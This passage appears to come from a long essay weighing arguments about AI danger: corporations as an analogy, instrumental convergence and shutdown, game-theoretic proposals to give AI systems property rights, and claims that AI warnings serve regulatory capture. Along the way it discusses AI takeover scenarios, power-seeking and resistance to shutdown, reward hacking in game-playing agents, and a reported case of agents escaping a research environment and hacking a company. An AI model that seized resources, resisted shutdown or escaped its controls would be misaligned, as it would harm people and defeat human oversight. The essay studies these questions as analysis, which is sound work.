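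Corporations do not fit the part of the argument for AI danger that concerns ability. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it, but other tasks are harder to divide. Garry Kasparov, for example, won a game of chess against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior in speed, in quality of thought or through the combined work of many members, and finds that corporations come closest to the last.

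Miles used a simulation to show how slowly adding people improves a strategy. Suppose each person proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the team always picks the best. The best of 100 ideas then averages about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which fit a standard deviation closer to 10.) Real companies would gain even less from having ten times the staff, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and the boss may not recognize the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a human expert but largely won the game. Miles thinks a corporation playing Go would have rejected that move.

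Corporations can do a lot of work in a year, but they react slowly because people have to make each decision. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. A company also can't copy its best engineer. It has to hire another, who needs time to learn the work and may disagree with the first. Software could react much faster, and with more computers it could run more copies of itself, all with the same goal.

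### What the replies concede

The difference in ability suggests a reply to Grace. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it employs a small part of humanity and larger groups are harder to coordinate. AI developers, by contrast, have reasons to keep making their systems more capable. People want to cure diseases that are now incurable, and competition makes other tasks harder. For example, a party that uses AI to win an election needs a better system once its opponents have one too. On this view, the argument for AI danger is about the systems this process eventually produces, which may be far more capable than any person or company.

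This reply answers the comparison but concedes Grace's point about the missing condition. The premise about ability has to mean that AI systems could overpower humanity. That is a much stronger claim than that they are cleverer than one person, and it needs its own defense. The reply also doesn't show that corporations are safe, since competition among ordinary companies might lead to a terrible outcome too, though far more slowly than AI is improving.

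The difference could also shrink, because it depends on corporations having human staff. Miles deliberately leaves out corporations that use AI. In the automated economy that Slate Star Codex imagined, software replaces the managers as well as the workers. Such a firm would have no one who could refuse an order or fear prison, and it would itself be an AI system rather than an analogy for one.

Another reply is that Grace chose the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company, so if danger grows with power, the record of governments should be better evidence. That record is worse than the record of companies. Governments have built stockpiles of nuclear weapons and several times apparently came close to using them, and some have seized enough power to bring disaster on millions of people. Companies may seem less dangerous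 partly because governments would never let them keep nuclear arsenals. But no government has ruled everybody or lasted forever, so the record doesn't clearly support either side. Someone who makes this reply accepts that human organizations are relevant evidence and disputes only what the evidence shows. The choice of which organizations to compare with AI is also political. A critic of capitalism naturally thinks of corporations as the organizations out of control, while a libertarian might think first of the state.

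A market economist can object to the premise about differing goals. Profit is what remains after a company has paid for its materials, wages and interest. Under competition, a company keeps making a profit only by offering customers something they value more than it costs to make. Profit therefore signals that the company is serving consumers, so its goal is closer to human goals than it seems.

The economist should admit that the signal gives more weight to people with more money and none to people without legal rights. Slave owners, for example, made profits while slavery was legal. So markets align companies with people only as long as people have money to spend and laws to protect them. People would lose both if AI systems took control. The economist can therefore explain why ordinary companies are tolerable, but hasn't shown that a much more powerful system would be.

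### From useful to pursued

Corporations show that an agent can find resources useful and still not take them by every possible means. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this the basis of a wider criticism. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
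- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad wants money, which would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful to AI systems therefore does not show that they would sacrifice humanity to get it.

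The usual way to close this gap is to argue that AI systems will be misaligned, with goals that differ from what people intended. Thorstad replies that it matters how much they differ. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause the disaster, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed disempowerment. The known failures are much less severe. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys instead collected keys and ignored the chests.

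Thorstad also tested a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to test treatments. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused for good moral reasons. That is evidence that a language model can understand an instruction without taking it absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about behavior, since a model that gives the right answer to a hypothetical question may not act on it when pursuing a goal.

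Thorstad's other target is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They define the power of a situation s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a situation by the most reward it could collect afterward, averaged over possible goals, with later rewards counting for less. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, situations with more options give more power. Being switched off leaves only one option, so most goals favor staying on.

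Suppose a far-sighted agent can either be switched off for good or enter a building with nine rooms and stay in whichever it likes. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten outcomes at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only one time in ten, so the agent avoids it the other nine times.

Thorstad's counterexample, which he calls Dreamland, replaces the single switched-off state with a connected group of 91 states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The best reward is then in Dreamland 91 times in 100. Either most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to behavior. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second answer. He says there are many crimes he could commit against an old lady crossing the road, but adding to the list does not make him more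 likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues also offer only a conjecture for the further step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others.

These objections weaken the proofs, but they do not show that AI systems would be safe. Carlsmith also doesn't need the full claim about many intelligent agents. He argues that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter greatly, and one very capable system might be enough. But a defender who falls back on "some" has to explain which systems and why, which would take the kind of detailed assumption about training and design that Thorstad says is missing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that AI systems will resist being switched off.

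Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Thorstad's paper, but other philosophers still rely on the thesis. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, answering critics of their own work, cite it as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation. Goldstein also coauthored the work Thorstad uses to argue that language models are less prone to misread their instructions, so one can evidently accept that point and keep the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

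Tarsney's exception connects the premise about resources to the one about ability. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that an AI system unsure of winning has less motive to fight and more to cooperate. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 to an agent, seizing everything is worth 100, and a failed attempt costs it 50. If p is its chance of success, it does better by seizing when

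100p − 50(1 − p) > 10, or p > 0.4.

A company that faces police, courts and rivals has far less than a 40 percent chance of succeeding in an attack, so it keeps trading. An agent that wanted resources just as much but had a 90 percent chance of success would do better to attack, unless it cared about the people it would harm. The argument for AI danger therefore depends on AI being both highly capable and unconcerned about people, and neither follows from the usefulness of resources.

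*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence that existing AI systems exploit loopholes in their instructions. The review found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough.

### Fearing a rich AI and accepting large firms

The argument for AI danger gives people who worry about AI systems gathering resources no reason to object equally to large human fortunes and large firms, although the proxy claim predicts that they will. They can believe that a supermarket chain tries to make as much money as it can, that its staff, competitors and the courts restrain it, and that nothing comparable would restrain a far more capable machine. Arbital's entry takes roughly this position. It treats a superintelligence as a mortal danger, and describes it as "derailing" to call corporations the real danger without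 first showing that superintelligences are harmless or improbable.

If large firms are tolerable because of the restraints on them, then a slow AI system with strong rivals and an owner who can switch it off should also be tolerable, however much money it handles. By the same reasoning, a firm should become more worrying as it replaces the people who could refuse its orders, even if its profits stay the same. Anyone who trusts AI because corporations have turned out reasonably well also needs a reason to think that the restraints on corporations would work on an AI system.

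A survey could separate dislike of wealth from fear of losing control by describing two supermarket chains with the same profits and market share. One has 100,000 employees and a board of directors, and the other is run by software that nobody can overrule. People who dislike great wealth should object to both about equally, while people who fear losing control should object much more to the second.

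## The proposal to let AI systems own property and trade

If an AI system earned all its money by selling software and medical advice to willing customers, paid its taxes, and after some years became richer than any human, someone who objects only to ill-gotten wealth should have no complaint. Several writers go further and argue that letting AI systems earn money and own property would make them safer, because they would then have something to lose.

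### Lawful wealth as a safeguard

Hanson thinks people fear AI out of prejudice and dread of change, and he argues on economic grounds that the fear is mostly misplaced. In his Quillette essay, he expects many organizations to supply competing AI systems, and customers and courts to punish those whose systems misbehave. The worst failures he foresees in this setting resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually do not destroy the rest of the world.

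Hanson also considers a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everyone else's assets and most humans die. Most working adults could already band together, kill the retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear being punished or becoming the targets of a second grab, rather than out of kindness. AI systems with no human kindness could have the same fears. But a coalition that expected to stay in power permanently would not, so the argument works only if power is likely to keep changing hands.

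Hanson advises against enslaving AI systems that might resent it. He argues that freeing them would cost their owners little, because AI systems are so easy to copy that competition would hold their wages close to what it costs to run them. Competing at those wages would hurt humans who applied for the same jobs.

Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, makes a related argument about alignment. An AI system may do what a person wants because it shares the person's values or because the person pays it. A system that cares only about paper clips could take a job, do the work properly and spend its wages on paper clips, and its employer would have no reason to mind. Getting an AI to share human values exactly may be extremely hard. It is much easier to get it to keep a bargain, which mainly requires a legal and economic setting in which it benefits from doing so. Barnett imagines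 humans in such a world living much as pensioners do now, on their capital and government benefits.

Barnett argues that even a very capable system would have reasons to trade rather than take everything. A takeover can fail, and every extra ally makes it more likely that somebody exposes the plot. The system could use its ability to earn high pay without running those risks. Newer models would also overtake it, so it would have reason to oppose a custom of robbing those who have become obsolete.

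Barnett goes too far in suggesting that a power-seeking AI would lose nothing by staying within the law. Theft gets more than trade if the thief is certain to succeed and the victim has nothing further to offer, because a buyer has to leave the seller with something. Barnett's argument therefore depends on how likely theft is to succeed and how much the AI would lose by attempting it, much as a company with a small chance of victory kept trading rather than attack.

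### A game between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) puts those odds and costs into a formal model. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is one of the philosophers who still rely on the thesis of instrumental convergence. Both think that a conflict between humans and AI could be catastrophic, and they propose to reduce the danger by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Hostility to wealth would be a strange explanation for their worry, since their proposal would let AI systems hold wealth of their own.

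The model concerns AI systems that can plan, that have somewhat different goals from humans, and whose power is very roughly comparable to ours. Under present law such a system is somebody's property. Its owner would gain by replacing it with a more obedient one, and the police and the courts would take the owner's side. The system therefore expects humans to switch it off or retrain it, and has a reason to strike first. Humans can work this out too. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs, where a higher number is better for the side that gets it:

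| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and humans likewise do better by attacking whatever it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two sides end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

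A peace treaty would not help, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue for breach. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed at will, under which humans could still put the AI to work for them. Such a right transfers value from humans to the AI. An obedient AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. A prize of 5,000 for a one-sided attack is enough to meet both conditions, but a prize of 3,999 is not, although each side would still have the same reason to attack. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

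Ordinary contracts avoid both problems because they create value. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, while an honest exchange gives each of them 3. If they don't trade for fear of being cheated, each gets 1. A right to sue lowers the cheat's payoff to 2, which is less than the 3 from an honest exchange. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If the humans kept the vaccine and withheld the computing time, a judge could order them to provide it.

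Each such deal yields far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the parties can repeat it, while an attack can happen only once. At 3 a round, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 rounds. If both sides expect to trade for long enough, each gains more from continued trade than from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would in general only raise the number of rounds needed. That is too generous to the model. If every round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

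3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d),

which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.999 the whole endless series is worth 3,000, and no number of rounds will make up the difference. With a trade every day, an agent could discount the future by nearly 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With a trade every month, it would have to discount by less than 1 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the thresholds are too, but a patient AI with frequent business is much safer in this model than an impatient one with occasional business. A chance in each round that trade will stop for good has the same effect as impatience.

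Salib told Daniel Filan in *44*, a podcast interview about the article, that if both sides foresee a date in the near future when trade stops being worthwhile, they should expect a war then. Each would want to strike before the other, which gives both a reason to attack earlier and earlier, back to the present. Even with no end in sight, trade is not the only stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly to persuade those systems that humans mean to trade.

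The model also applies only to AI systems of intermediate power. Humans can simply control weaker ones. The article says "We are dead either way" if systems are strong enough to win with few losses and have no use for trade.

### What humans would have to sell

The proposal depends on trade staying worthwhile for a long time, even if AI does everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein argue that such an AI would still buy things from people because of comparative advantage, the standard explanation of why rich and poor countries trade.

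Suppose a human can make 1 unit of food or 1 tool in an hour, while an AI can make 100 units of food or 1,000 tools. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 tools for each unit of food it makes, while the human gives up only 1. If they trade at 5 tools per unit of food, the human can spend an hour making food and exchange it for 5 tools instead of making 1. The AI gives up 5 tools for that food instead of the 10 it would forgo by making the food itself. Any rate between 1 and 10 tools per unit of food leaves both better off.

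Greater ability can widen this range. An AI that could make a million tools an hour, but still only 100 units of food, would gain by trading any number of tools fewer than 10,000 for each unit of the human's food. Salib and Goldstein conclude that more capable systems might want human help for longer than people expect. This conclusion depends on what the AI gets better at making. If it could make 1,000 units of food an hour and still 1,000 tools, both it and the human would give up 1 tool to make each unit of food, so neither would gain from trading.

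The example also leaves out the land needed to feed the human, which could hold solar panels instead. Suppose the plot that feeds one person would produce enough electricity to run the AI for an hour a day, which is worth 1,000 tools. The person works eight hours and makes 8 units of food, for which the AI would pay at most 80 tools. A landlord who rents to the highest bidder will rent to the AI. The worker still has a comparative advantage but starves, because being able to gain from trade doesn't guarantee that either party will earn enough to live on.

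A person who owns the plot collects more rent because of the change that ruins the worker, and can keep enough land to grow their own food. So the more AI drives down wages, the more human survival depends on owning property and on other parties respecting that ownership.

Salib and Goldstein accept that wages could fail in this way. They write that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of computer chips might hire people, who can look after its machines and don't need chips to live. A very capable AI might also end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. In the interview with Filan, Salib agreed that nothing guarantees wages at any particular level, and that trade can fail if explaining a job to a human costs more than the job is worth. Filan's example was sweeping the floor around servers so delicate that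 a human would need to know which broom could touch which part.

Barnett is more hopeful about wages. The Amish earn money by selling novelty goods to customers who don't especially care about Amish welfare, and a tiny share of spending in an enormous economy could support many human craftspeople. That requires AI systems, or the people who own them, to want human work for its own sake.

### Assadi's case for property without human labor

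In *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would leave humans alone because robbing them would make all property less secure. His argument does not depend on human labor staying valuable, and humans might do no useful work and live on rents and dividends.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi answers that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the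 grain harvest by 40 percent.

The Russian figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a civil war was going on at the same time and the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were producing the goods. Humans in Assadi's future would produce nothing, so AI systems could take their land without discouraging any work. The host makes this objection in Filan's *48*, a February 2026 interview with Assadi. The line between those who still do something useful and those who don't would be obvious, so the useful would have little to fear from a rule that took property from the rest.

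Assadi replied by imagining three types of AI of increasing ability. The weakest type may be useful today, but it will one day be as obsolete as humans and have savings of its own, so it would be foolish to help establish a rule that the useless may be robbed. Engineers might keep AI systems from becoming obsolete by continually upgrading them, but Assadi asked why people couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan answered that software is easier to inspect and modify than a brain. That seems right, at least for people who have not become software themselves.

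The proposal also shows that a society can draw lines between kinds of property. Assadi would let humans keep owning land, companies and computers but not AI systems, and compares the change to the end of slavery. Abolition canceled a whole class of property claims and left the others in place. If humans can take one kind of property from one kind of owner without undermining other property rights, AI systems could perhaps do the same to humans.

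Assadi therefore has to argue that AI systems would find no convenient new line to agree on, and considers three candidates. A single AI that surpassed all of civilization would need no rules of property, because it would have nobody to coordinate with. Such an AI might emerge if AI systems rapidly improved their own software. In a model Assadi discusses, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress feeds on itself and speeds up. Assadi thinks *r* has recently had about an even chance of being above 1, but puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because the supply of chips would be fixed during one and the AI systems would have to produce all their own data. Someone who thinks the chance of an explosion is much higher should have less confidence in the proposal.

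Another possibility is that a group of AI systems could cooperate well enough to plunder everyone else without coming to fear one another. Assadi doubts it, because even perfectly rational parties may hide their strength or be unable to bind themselves to a promise. They might jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly build in a back door. The last possibility is a split with AIs on one side and humans on the other. Assadi thinks mixed coalitions are at least as likely, and that denying AI systems any rights is the surest way to unite them, as slavery united slaves.

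Assadi names two differences from Salib and Goldstein. Their argument depends on AI systems wanting human labor, and they take alignment as given, whereas Assadi expects property rights to improve it. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover the cost of training one only if the system chose to repay it, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to build systems that want to do so. This incentive is real but narrow, because an AI could pay its debts for years without caring what happens to anyone else. Letting AI systems keep their wages could also discourage companies from building them at all.

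Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, and Barnett has also moved there. The company would probably benefit if fewer people feared AI. That is a reason to check the argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is false.

### Ants, commons and colonies

The best-known objection is that humans do not trade with ants. If we want the ground under an anthill, we take it, and a sufficiently advanced AI might treat us the same way. Katja Grace answers that the main obstacle with ants is language. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted and agree on a price, and AI systems can already talk to us. Assadi adopts this answer and adds that it is hard to bargain with a creature that wants to eat you.

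Language removes one obstacle to hiring ants, but they might still be a poor choice for the job. A plumber who could talk to ants would compare their price, including the cost of keeping a colony in the building, with the price of a pipe-cleaning robot. The human body is the best possible equipment for few tasks, and an AI that could design its own equipment would gradually find replacements. The best hope for ants or humans would then be to own property rather than rely on being hired.

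Critics who doubt that ownership would protect them can cite many historical examples, including enclosure in England. Between about 1760 and 1830, enclosure acts let landowners fence off land on which villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel. This was lawful because the landowners had friends in Parliament. Defenders of enclosure say that it helped to raise farm output and that living standards eventually rose for every class. Both sides can be right, since enclosure may have made England richer while many of the villagers who lost their rights stayed poor for the rest of their lives.

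Assadi has studied the colonial cases and thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. Britain left much property in India in Indian hands, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The United States broke treaties when it removed the Cherokee from their lands in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was bad policy even for the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. Assadi accepts one clear case, Tasmania, in which taking everything may have benefited the conquerors. Settlers there had modern weapons and met a small, isolated population that had lost much of its technology and had no authorities to negotiate with.

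The Cherokee case is stronger evidence against Assadi's theory than the post suggests. The removal may have been costly, but it happened, and white farmers went on buying, selling and investing without concluding that their own land was next. Owners can feel secure while a neighboring group loses its property under the law, as long as they are confident that they belong to the protected group. Assadi concludes from the history that expropriation is more likely if a separate and overwhelmingly powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts humanity, and less likely if many kinds of AI join human institutions gradually. On that view, a better comparison is Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach, since Amazon is vastly better organized than he is but does not take his cart.

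Amazon is also subject to the courts. Another objection is that the strongest parties write the law and could impoverish humans without breaking it, through small print, manipulative advertising and lobbying. Barnett expects AI systems to enforce future law, but he expects that law to develop from ours and powerful AIs to restrain one another, as powerful humans do now. Humans would then be something like foreign investors, with enforceable claims but no say in the rules. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies often do well in that position because a government that taxed them out of business would lose the benefits of trading with them, though this protects them only while they have something to trade.

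Their own calculations about war show that a weaker party can end up with a small share even from a successful bargain. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each expects 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more than 40. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 percent, it expects 76 percent from fighting, so humans can keep at most 24 percent in any deal it would accept. Peace is still possible, but a law that gave humans half of everything would not survive.

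### Three worries about a rich AI

Even if none of this goes wrong, AI systems could get rich honestly. Hanson expects their wealth to grow faster than ours if they are more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. They might also collect what economists call agency rents, the extra income that managers can take when distant owners can't monitor them.

Small differences in growth add up quickly. Let AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth and increase it by 30 percent a year, while humans have 99 percent and increase theirs by 3 percent. The two are equal when

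0.01 × 1.30ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ,

which gives t ≈ 20 years. Humans are then about 1.8 times as rich as they were at the start. After 30 years they are 2.4 times as rich and own about 8 percent of everything. After 40 they own less than 1 percent, and they have still never had a bad year.

People may dislike this for different reasons. Some may mind the falling share itself. Only this worry resembles envy, since nobody in the example has become poorer, and the proxy claim is most likely to be right here. But a smaller share can hurt even people who feel no envy, because the amount of land is fixed. Total wealth in the example grows by a factor of about 3.5 in the first 20 years. If the price of land rises as fast, a landless family that has become 1.8 times as rich can buy only about half as much land as before, while people who already own land do well.

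Loss of political power is a separate concern, because wealth pays for lobbying, newspapers and campaigns, and a group with 1 percent of the wealth may no longer decide anything important. Hanson treats this worry as a kind of fear of change, but a citizen of a small country could have the same worry about a much richer neighbor without disliking rich people.

The worry about catastrophic AI risk is mostly a fear that AI systems will seize people's property or do something worse, and letting them earn money honestly does not ease that fear. Salib and Goldstein take it seriously. They worry that legal rights could prevent an early war that humans might have won, and that the AI could then use its earnings to become far more powerful and attack when humans have no chance. They think rights would still reduce the danger on balance, because in their model the alternative is immediate war. But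 they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight or spend its money on weapons or political influence, and it would have to disclose how it used its computers. It would also have no right to copy itself freely or keep its affairs private.

These rules let an AI become as rich as it can but restrict what it can do with the money. Someone who disliked wealth would cap the wealth and leave its use unrestricted. The proxy claim predicts that worry disappears once an AI gets rich lawfully, and the most detailed proposal for lawful AI wealth counts against it, because two scholars who want AI systems to prosper still fear what a prosperous one could do. Their reasons don't show why the public worries, and the public's reasons may be cruder.

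### Inequality among humans after AI

The growth example treats humans as one group, but most of them own very little. Hanson, an economist who thinks most fears of AI are overblown, divides the world into three groups: the AIs; the people who own AIs or things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land; and everyone else. Almost everybody today belongs to the last group and lives on wages. If AI took over most jobs suddenly, Hanson writes, those people would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve.

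His remedy is also a market one. People, or benefactors on their behalf, would buy insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. The payouts would come from a worldwide portfolio of assets that would be valuable in that event. He prefers this to national taxes on the AI industry because the industry may be concentrated in a few countries. However, the insurance has to be in place before the jobs are lost, and the people who most need it are the least able to afford the premiums.

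An admirer of markets could still object to the result, even if nobody went hungry. Part of the case for capitalism is that newcomers can beat the rich. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. Even with a lot of money, the right people are difficult to hire because they are rare, hard to recognize and often care more about their own project than a salary. Software that does the work of the best engineer has none of these drawbacks, and anyone who can pay for the computers can run a thousand copies. The advantage would then go to whoever had the most capital when such software arrived. A talented person with no money would have nothing to offer that the owners could not already buy, and the ranking of rich and poor might hardly change again.

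That outcome could occur even if the AI systems followed their owners' instructions perfectly, and their obedience would make the owners' position more secure. It isn't certain, because heirs waste fortunes and voters in a democracy can tax them. But since the industrial revolution, governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and workers could strike. A government that got its revenue and its army from machines would need much less from its people. Anyone who wants a lasting guaranteed income therefore has good reason to get it into law while employers still need staff.

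## The charge from defenders of markets that AI warnings serve regulation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), a defender of markets, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI will make nearly everyone better off unless regulation prevents it. He called the public fear of AI a moral panic, and suspected that some of the people spreading it would profit from the rules they wanted.

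His model of such campaigns comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that businesses often want regulation to protect them, not relief from it. London's weavers, for instance, got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta. The title refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold untaxed moonshine, supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed. Politicians could hardly campaign on moonshine profits, so they needed a public justification such as protecting the Sabbath.

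In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out startups and open-source developers. That would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to solve the problem of banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger afterward, though he doesn't show that the law was the cause.

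The bootleggers-and-Baptists model explains how a rule attracts support, but not whether the rule is needed. Alcohol, for example, damaged people's livers regardless of how much bootleggers earned. Andreessen accepts this, since he says that opportunists use reformers as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

Andreessen therefore also argues that the danger is unreal. AI is code that people own and control, he writes, and because it is not alive it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. But instrumental convergence requires only a system that acts to reach a goal, and a chess program defends its king without being alive. He also asks what observation would prove the worriers wrong. That challenge is fairer, and some relevant observations now exist. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging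 Face had first broken out of a controlled research environment. This falls far short of extinction, but it is evidence that people don't always control the software they own.

Andreessen then returns to motives, saying that some AI developers call their work dangerous to make it sound important, that safety researchers are paid to be pessimists, and that AI risk has become a cult. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that accusing people of belonging to a cult does not answer whether AI will kill us. Jacobs agrees with Andreessen's conclusion, because he sees no plausible way for AI to do so, but he finds the argument for it empty.

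### Marx and the manifesto

Andreessen treats the fear that AI's owners will take all the wealth as a revival of Marx's prediction about the owners of factories and machines. He replies that an owner makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible. Tesla started with an expensive sports car, used the proceeds to develop cheaper models, and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. In the same way, competition should push down the price of AI until everybody can afford it, and customers should get most of the benefit.

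This is a good explanation of why chatbots are cheap, but it doesn't explain where customers will get their income. Someone who loses a $60,000 salary and gains free use of software worth $2,000 a year is $58,000 worse off. Andreessen expects new jobs to appear as falling prices leave people with more to spend, and he later added that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But a worker can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food, like the worker in the example whose landlord preferred solar panels. The Tesla story isn't evidence against inequality either, since the owner made the largest fortune on earth while supplying customers with cars.

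A few months later, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, listing "existential risk" beside sustainability, tech ethics and risk management as names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. He traced many of the ideas behind the campaign to communism, and wrote that people who believe them suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values.

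This comes closer to the proxy claim than Hanson does, who blames prejudice against machine minds. But in the manifesto Andreessen only asserts the claim, without tracing any argument about AI to a communist source. The argument about resources has a different source, since Omohundro took his rational agent from economics. The list is also so broad that it includes risk management, which banks and insurers practice for profit.

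### Sacks and Anthropic

The charge of capture reached the White House in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published a speech. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. Clark expects AI to advance very far and is "deeply afraid" because its developers can neither fully explain nor predict it. He recalled an AI system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to get a high score in a boat-racing video game. It never finished the race, but drove the boat in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, to run over the same scoring barrel again and again.

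David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

Clark had actually asked for disclosure. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, their users' mental health and systems that misbehave. He too had questioned motives, saying that some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince everyone that AI is just a tool.

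Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no business sense.

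The argument started again in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks cohosts. Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and that models would wait in long queues while China went ahead. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of computers, and restaurants can change their menus without an inspector's approval.

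### What a theory of capture predicts

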